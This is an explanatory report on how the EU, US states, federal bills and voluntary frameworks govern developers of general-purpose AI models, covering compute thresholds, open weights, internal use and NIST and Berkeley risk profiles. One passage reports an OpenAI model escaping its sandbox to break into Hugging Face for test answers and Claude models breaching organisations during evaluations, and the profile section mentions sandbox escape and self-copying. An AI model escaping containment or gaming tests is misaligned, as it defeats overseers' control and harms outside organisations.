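# Governance of General-Purpose AI and Foundation Model Developers in the United States and Abroad

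## What is being governed, and with what kinds of rules?

The governance of general-purpose AI consists of the laws, official programmes and voluntary documents that governments and other bodies direct at the companies that train general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform many different tasks, from drafting a contract to writing software, and other firms can build them into their own products. Most of the measures date from 2023 or later, and their force varies widely. As of early December 2026, the European Union (EU) has a binding statute with fines, and California, New York and Illinois have statutes on the most advanced models. The United States has no such federal statute, although a bill is before Congress.

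The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*EU AI Act*, 2024), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and is suitable for integration into many downstream products. Researchers use several related terms. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) uses "general-purpose" as the broadest term, "foundation model" for the large-scale, highly capable models within that category, and "frontier model" for the most capable of all. Because these boundaries are loose, statutes tend to use numerical thresholds instead, usually based on the amount of computation used in training.

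A model is also distinct from a system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The company that trains the model is the "developer" in US law and the "provider" in the AI Act.

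### Why rules address the developer

AI regulation began with rules for particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview groups AI systems into four levels of risk according to what they do. Software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or assists a surgeon is high-risk. This approach works well where a product has an intended purpose, because the regulator then knows whom an error might harm and which authority understands the field.

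A general-purpose model has no single purpose of this sort. Barrett and colleagues point out that GPT-4 powered both chatbots and GitHub Copilot, which writes code. A small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. EU lawmakers came to this problem recently. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised EU legislators. They then added separate rules for models to a text organised around uses.

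Developers discover some of what a model can do only after they have trained it. Training optimises a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, which only partly matches what the developer wants. Tests before release also leave gaps. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A regulator therefore cannot list in advance every property that would make a model safe, as it might for a boiler. Rules for developers mostly prescribe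 a process instead, requiring them to test the model, document it, monitor it after release and report what goes wrong.

The developer also has the most information about the model. It knows the training data, the results of internal tests and the problems that arose during development, and much of this never becomes public. Barrett and colleagues therefore conclude that each company should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has substantially better information or capability than others in the supply chain. That principle has limits, since a hospital or bank knows far more than the developer about the setting where it uses a model.

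Whether to regulate models or their uses remains politically contested. The Trump administration's National AI Policy Framework of March 2026, a four-page set of recommendations to Congress, leans towards regulating uses. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, it focuses on demonstrable harms and opposes state laws that regulate model development. The EU regulates both, but on different schedules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU's model rules are already enforceable, but that amendments to the Act have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

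### From the training run to the product

A US company training a new frontier model first gathers and filters text, images and code from across the internet. Copyright and privacy law can apply here, and the AI Act will later require the company to publish a summary of the content. During pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can measure the size of the training run before anyone knows what the model can do, and lawmakers usually use that size to determine when rules apply.

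The company then refines the model in post-training, alternating between further training and tests until the results meet its specifications. A rule can require evaluations for dangerous capabilities at this stage. A government laboratory can also run its own tests if the developer grants access.

Many developers next use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or assist research. Outsiders know least about this stage, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. EU law is also weakest here. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the obligations apply once the developer places the model on the market. California's SB 53 also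 covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models.

Events in July 2026 showed that the gap before release matters in practice. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of test answers. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. These intrusions began in tests rather than in a customer's product, so a rule that starts at release would have come too late for any model still in development.

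Release is the main trigger for obligations under EU law. The law calls this "placing on the market", which means first making the model available in the EU, whether for payment or free of charge. The duty falls on the provider, wherever it is headquartered. After release, a provider can still change or withdraw a model it offers through an online service, but it cannot recall published weights, the numerical parameters that the model has learned. Rules on the developer can therefore change little once the weights are published.

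Another firm now builds a customer-service chatbot on the model. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the model and the system can have different providers, and that obligations may apply to both. The developer must give the chatbot firm documentation about the model, and the chatbot firm can complain to the European Commission if it suspects that the developer has broken the rules. The two companies may also face different regulators. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises models, while national authorities supervise most systems built by firms other than the model's developer. Once many products depend on a model, it becomes harder to fix because a change can disrupt all of them.

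### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Most AI initiatives around the world are ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU chose binding rules instead. Lawyers call non-binding rules soft law and binding rules hard law, but several intermediate forms exist. The table arranges them all by legal force, not by how much they change a developer's conduct.

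| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance or profile | An agency, university or industry group | Nobody, unless the developer or an outsider chooses to | No direct consequence |
| Company promise | The developer, sometimes together with a government | Mainly the developer itself | Bad publicity, and possibly a claim that the company misled the public |
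| Agreement with government | An agency and a developer jointly | The agency, within the access that the developer grants | Usually no more than the end of cooperation |
| Code of practice | Experts and companies, with a regulator's support | The regulator, for companies that sign | Loss of an accepted way to show compliance; penalties only under the law behind the code |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Auditors, certifiers or customers | Loss of a certificate or of a legal presumption of compliance |
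| Statute | A legislature | A regulator or the courts | Corrective orders, fines or lawsuits |

A profile applies a general risk-management framework to one kind of technology or use. Barrett and colleagues based their profile for general-purpose models on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They then used the profile to assess GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 from public information alone, and rated steps "unclear" when they found too little information. Anyone may assess a developer this way, but the developer has no duty to supply the missing information. Barrett and colleagues consider the profile insufficient on its own and call for mandatory standards.

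Company promises include safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated these frameworks in 2025, and cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Barrett and colleagues concluded from OpenAI's leadership crisis in late 2023 that a company's promises depend on the people who run it.

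NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) has entered voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate their models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to National Law Review. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its partners. These agreements give officials information they would otherwise lack, but no general power to stop a release.

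The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is closer to law. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. A technical standard can carry more weight than the code. When a European standards body adopts a standard at the Commission's request and the Commission accepts it, a company that follows this "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

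Under a statute, the regulator no longer depends on the company's consent. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Corrective orders may deter companies more than fines do. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

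US executive orders are hard to place in this ranking. A president uses them to instruct federal agencies, and they can bind companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power. A successor can cancel them without a vote in Congress.

### From promises to enforcement, 2023–2026

The US federal government started with voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, to protect model weights from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same matters came into force, and they set no penalty for breaking them.

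President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs, security measures and safety-test results to the government, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Much of the rest of the order gave tasks to agencies, such as directing NIST to write guidance. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a regulation requiring regular reports, but it never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the basis for the reporting duty, but NIST's published guidance remained available for voluntary use.

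California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo yearly independent audits. It would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His second argument supports regulating how models are used. Supporters of the bill could answer that the gravest misuse is not confined to particular settings, and that only the developer can test for it before release.

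Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency and outside verification. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which still applies to the developers of the largest models but relies on disclosure and incident reports. It omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements.

The EU moved more slowly and did not reverse course. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission could not fine developers that ignored those duties until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The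 European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

The main laws and bills as of early December 2026 are these:

- The EU AI Act places documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models, and safety duties on providers of the most advanced ones.
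- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties on large frontier developers.
- Illinois has a frontier safety law of its own, the third such state statute.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, which Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes, would require public disclosure, incident reports and independent review; it remains a bill, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of its two authors is reworking it.
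- South Korea's framework act on AI sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors.
- China's Interim Measures of 2023 regulate generative AI services that companies offer to the public.
- Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets national policy and asks companies to cooperate, without fines.

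## Which models and developers do the rules cover?

Most of these laws cover a model once its training compute passes a set threshold, and several reserve the heavier duties for companies above a certain size. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The laws count the total number of operations used in training, not how many the hardware performs per second.

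The US figures in the table come from the texts of *California SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The EU's 10^25 figure comes from the AI Act, and its 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). South Korea set its figure in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

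| Law or bill | Training compute | Size of company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, images or video (indicative) | No test | In force |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | No test | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | "Large" developers: over $500 million gross revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | In force |
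| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, with further risk criteria | No test for the safety duties | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Over the past 36 months, with affiliates. "Large": over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill |

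Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York's original law covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The legislature replaced this with California's revenue test before the law took effect. Illinois then followed both states closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, a company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold is still a "frontier developer", but has fewer duties. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

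South Korea uses the 10^26 figure to define "high-performance AI", according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Revenue matters only for a separate duty, which requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. The decree applies this duty to companies with total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* describes these thresholds as exceptionally high.

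The FRONTIER Act's figures could still change. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill in a House committee in September 2026.

### Estimating training compute

Developers and outside researchers usually estimate the compute of a large language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the training software calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

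Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but well under half of the US threshold. To reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of this size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

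The EU's lower threshold covers far smaller models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign Code of Practice* reports that the guidelines illustrate it with eight models that have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model above it that can only transcribe speech lacks the generality that the Act requires.

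The formula works best for pre-training. For models that activate only part of their network for each token, N counts only the active parameters. Post-training adds more compute, and California, New York and Illinois all count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications together with the original training run. The AI Act's Recital 111 goes further and includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

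### How many models cross each line

No public register lists the models above each threshold, so the available counts are estimates, and most are old. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies about missing training summaries. That figure is a rough minimum for the number of companies with models above the EU's lowest threshold, because it excludes providers that had published their summaries.

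Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Sources disagree on whether any model had reached 10^26 FLOP by September 2025. The Asia Business Daily reported that month that no Korean or foreign model had, although the Korean government expected some to do so soon. Epoch AI's estimates already placed xAI's Grok 4, released that July, well above 10^26. Such disagreements are hard to resolve because most leading developers no longer publish parameter or token counts. In January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* still predicted that the Korean test would cover only a very limited set of models.

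These figures predate most 2026 models, so the current numbers are almost certainly higher. The number of companies has probably grown less, since few can pay for training runs of this size. In a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin referred to "the handful of companies" that the federal bill would cover.

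### Models that another company modifies

Many businesses fine-tune an existing model on their own data instead of training one from scratch. Under the EU guidelines, such a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission assumes a significant change when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to further training on 5.2 trillion tokens and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

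A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. These amounts are only a fallback, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents them as the general rule.

The one-third test applies only to downstream companies. Under the guidelines, a developer's later changes to its own model are part of that model's life cycle and never produce a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A downstream company that meets the test usually has to document only its own changes. If it has modified a model with systemic risk, however, the Future of Life Institute notes that it takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

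A Commission spokesperson defended this approach in The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*, saying that a company making a small modification should not be unduly burdened. But a small amount of compute can greatly change a model's behaviour. The fine-tuning that made models warmer but less reliable would have used far less than one-third of the original compute.

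US state law has no equivalent fraction. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold. Read naturally, this means a company fine-tuning someone else's model must itself use more than 10^26 operations before the law applies to it. This is not certain, because the definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers, but its list does not mention fine-tuning.

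### Open weights and internal use

The AI Act exempts providers of some open models from part of the documentation duties. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires separate permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Llama 3.1 405B could not qualify under any licence.

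The three US state laws contain no open-source exemption. They define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. The FRONTIER Act would also treat releasing an existing model's weights as a possible "substantial modification". A developer that had offered a model only through an online service would then have to reassess the model's catastrophic risk before publishing its weights, which is irreversible.

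American and European rules differ more on models that a company never releases. California's coverage begins when a developer starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. Illinois has very similar definitions. New York's law covers models that a company develops or operates even partly in the state, and the FRONTIER Act would cover a model that a company uses in interstate commerce without offering it to anyone.

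EU law mostly applies from release, but it can also cover some unreleased models. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes a developer's own model only where the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore fall under the Act if it kept a model private but relied on it to run a service for European customers. In Shin & Kim's summary, South Korea's act defines a developer as a person who "develops and provides AI", which suggests that the act does not cover purely internal models.

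### Is training compute a good test?

Compute has a practical advantage over every other criterion because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. It can budget for its legal duties and prepare the necessary tests while the model is still in development. The Commission's spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find the EU test fairly easy to apply. Predictability also matters in California, where the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting no later than January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute is less suited to outside verification, since outsiders depend on estimates when developers publish nothing.

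A high threshold also spares small firms, because training at the frontier costs so much that a start-up or university laboratory will rarely cross 10^26 operations by accident. The California Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", although it acknowledged in the same findings that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

The main objection is that training compute is an increasingly poor proxy for what a model can do, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B and below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. In DeepSeek's own technical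 report, the model still outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, widens the gap because the small model acquires much of the large one's ability. Suppose a company trains a model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The training takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's general-purpose threshold. Generating the tokens takes about 8.1 × 10^23 more. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the total passes that threshold but remains far below 10^25. The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covered some distilled models directly, but the amended act does not.

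Developers can also use more compute at inference, when the model answers a question. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries several solutions and picks the best, can solve harder tasks with no further training, but none of the thresholds counts this extra compute.

Rising budgets therefore push more ordinary models over a fixed threshold, while better methods let dangerous models stay below it. The FRONTIER Act would address only the first problem, because it would let the Commerce Department official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the thresholds, but efficiency gains would more often call for lowering them.

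Lawmakers have three main alternatives. One is revenue, which is easy to verify from a company's accounts but measures the company rather than the model. In California, a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a highly capable system and never count as a large developer, while a modest laboratory owned by a large retailer would count because the law adds the revenue of affiliates. The test also lags, since a company that passes $500 million during one year becomes "large" only in the next. The FRONTIER Act narrows these gaps by adding development spending and recalculating every month, although even a company that spends billions needs over $50 million in revenue to reach the "large" tier. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticizes the Korean rules for foreign firms more broadly, arguing that revenue and user thresholds are arbitrary and that the government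 should base oversight on a system's actual risk.

Capability tests are the most direct measure of what lawmakers care about. But a developer can run them in full only after it has trained the model, and by then it may already be using the model internally. The results also depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try to bring out a dangerous ability, and a developer that could escape regulation with a low score would have little reason to try hard.

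A regulator with designation powers can bring a model under the rules even if it falls below every numerical threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that reaching 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets the legal test, which is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model falls short, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using criteria such as benchmark results, the number of users and the quality of the training data. DLA Piper observes that the Commission keeps broad leeway to decide what "the most advanced models" means, so a developer below the threshold cannot be sure in advance whether its model will be designated.

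Compute still makes sense as a first filter for identifying the few developers that must test their models thoroughly, provided that a regulator can add models the filter misses. The EU combines a compute threshold with this power, but California, New York and Illinois would have to amend their statutes to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

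## What does a voluntary risk-management profile ask of a developer?

Because a voluntary profile binds nobody, it needs no compute threshold and can address every developer, including those whose models were trained with well under 10^26 operations. It mostly covers how a company makes decisions: who looks for a risk, how they measure it, how much risk the company will accept and who can stop a project. The two main profiles for general-purpose models come from NIST and the University of California, Berkeley, and both build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

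### The framework behind the profiles

According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's web page on the subject, NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023 after taking public comments on several drafts. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply it, so a bank with a credit-scoring model and a laboratory training a frontier model can work from the same text. The framework groups their tasks into four functions:

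- Govern covers the organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility.
- Map covers the search for risks, starting from what the system is for and whom it could affect.
- Measure covers tests and ratings of the system's safety, security, privacy, fairness and similar qualities.
- Manage covers decisions about which risks to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept.

The organisation works on Govern throughout and repeats the other three functions as the system changes. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes a result to reach. Map 1, for example, concerns the system's context, and an organisation meets Map 1.5 once it has decided and documented its risk tolerance. The framework does not prescribe a tolerance level. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory.

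A profile keeps this numbering and adds its own advice under the subcategories. Govern 1.7, for instance, concerns the safe retirement of AI systems. Here NIST's profile for generative AI adds considerations for chatbots, such as users' emotional attachment to the product. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), the Berkeley profile, adds that a developer that has published a model's weights cannot retire the systems that others have built with them. It therefore refers the developer to its advice under Manage 2.4, which is to release a model in stages.

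NIST uses the same method with its other frameworks. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a December 2025 draft that applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI and proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each subcategory.

### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST published the Generative AI Profile, also known as AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

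- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, meaning confident but false output
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation, in which outputs become too alike
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on a system and emotional attachment to it
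- damage to information integrity, for example through large-scale disinformation
- weaker information security, including easier hacking
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning faults that enter through other companies' data, software or models

The profile then suggests just over 200 actions. Each has a code that identifies its subcategory, so GV-1.3-001 is the first action under Govern 1.3. A column beside each action lists the risks it addresses, so a developer worried about biological weapons can find the relevant actions across all four functions.

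Govern 1.3 concerns how much risk management a system needs. In Barrett and colleagues' selection from AI 600-1, the suggested actions include defining tiers of risk, setting minimum thresholds for approving deployment and checking the model periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. The organisation should also have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. NIST leaves each organisation to choose the actions that fit its goals and priorities and to set its own minimum thresholds.

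### The revision ordered in 2025

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from March, still listed the revision among the agency's tasks. In August a notice above the online text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) described a revised version as in progress. NIST does not appear to have published one by the end of November 2026, so the 2023 text remains current. The framework's name has not changed so far either. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated and retitled by 30 September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

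The clearest target in the framework is Govern 3, which concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. The same changes would affect more of AI 600-1, since environmental impacts and information integrity are two of its twelve risks, but the instruction names only the framework. The instruction does not mention thresholds, testing or decisions to halt a project, so the parts that matter most to a frontier developer will stay as they are if NIST goes no further.

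Companies that already use the framework worry about broader changes. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Department of Commerce in February. They expected "targeted modifications" and asked officials to preserve the framework's core structure and functions, in which their members had invested heavily. Profile writers have a similar interest, because renumbering the framework would force them to rearrange their guidance. NIST has continued to build on the framework and in April 2026 released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

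### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and their co-authors published the first version of their profile in 2023. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls version 1.1, dated January 2025, the first annual update. It still appears to be the latest version, but the team finished it before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, so its guidance on legal duties includes the order's reporting requirements. It also predates the EU's Code of Practice.

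AI 600-1 is for anyone who builds or uses generative AI, whereas the Berkeley profile is mainly for the few developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Barrett and colleagues also expect it to help outside evaluators, regulators and companies that build applications. The profile covers developers of any size, open-weight projects, research models and models intended only for a company's own staff, so it also applies before release.

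The authors single out nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile:

| What the developer should do | AI RMF subcategory |
|---|---|
| Go through the other steps before each major decision to continue or stop | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk tasks for which it has sufficient information or ability, or much more than others | Govern 2.1 |
| Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Map 1.5 |
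| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | Map 1.1 |
| Judge whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
| Have red teams, people who deliberately attack the model, look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and gradual increases in scale | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
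| Report risk factors to application builders, regulators, users and affected communities | Govern 4.2 |

The profile goes furthest beyond a general framework in its guidance on catastrophic harm (Map 5.1). This guidance covers cases where many applications fail at once because they share a model, as well as manipulation of users and help with weapons. It also covers loss of control, such as a model that can escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and copy itself to another computer. The profile predates the Hugging Face break-in by about eighteen months. Such an escape was therefore foreseeable, but because the profile is voluntary, it gave no company a duty to prepare for one.

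Responsibility for each risk depends on who can do something about it. Suppose a firm builds a chatbot that advises tenants on housing law. The model's developer should test for dangerous capabilities, document the limits of the model's knowledge and take precautions against foreseeable misuse. The chatbot firm should study what tenants will ask and how a wrong answer would harm them. It should ask the developer for any information it lacks, and report serious faults that could affect other customers. If it fine-tunes the model, it should also consider the testing guidance for developers, because the new version may have abilities the original lacked.

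These duties can overlap. A company is responsible for a task if it has, or reasonably believes it might have, enough information or ability to act constructively, even if another company could also do it. A developer therefore cannot pass a risk to its customers just because they could also have noticed it.

Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar separation inside the developer, which auditors call "three lines of defence". The research team manages the risks of its own work and reports to the chief executive. A risk-management team reports to the board of directors or its risk committee, and internal auditors report to the board or its audit committee. Staff who object to a release can then reach the board without going through the people who want to release the model.

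### One threshold from start to finish

A worked example shows how these steps fit together. A company planning a frontier model fears the model could help people without scientific training develop a biological weapon. The company, its threshold and its test results are invented, but the steps follow the profile.

Before training, the company lists this misuse as foreseeable (Map 1.1) and sets a threshold (Map 1.5). It will not release the model if novices who use it succeed at test tasks at least 10 percentage points more often than novices with only web search. The tasks are harmless substitutes that experts designed to require similar skills. AI 600-1 also suggests asking outside groups what they would find unacceptable, so the company consults biosecurity specialists before setting the threshold.

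The company then trains the model in steps of increasing size and tests each version before paying for the next. Some abilities appear partially in smaller models, when responding to them is easier and cheaper. After each step, the company decides whether to continue or stop (Manage 1.1).

Once the full model is ready, a red team attacks it and the company runs its study (Measure 1.1). Ten of the 50 novices with a web search succeed, or 20%. With the model, 14 of 50 succeed, or 28%. The measured gain is 8 points, which is below the threshold. But the groups are small, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

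1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 50) ≈ 0.17

The result is therefore consistent with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 25. To narrow the margin to 2 points, the company would need about 3,500 people in each group. Whether the model passes depends on how the company worded the threshold. It passes if the measured gain counts, but fails if the company must show that the true gain is probably below 10 points.

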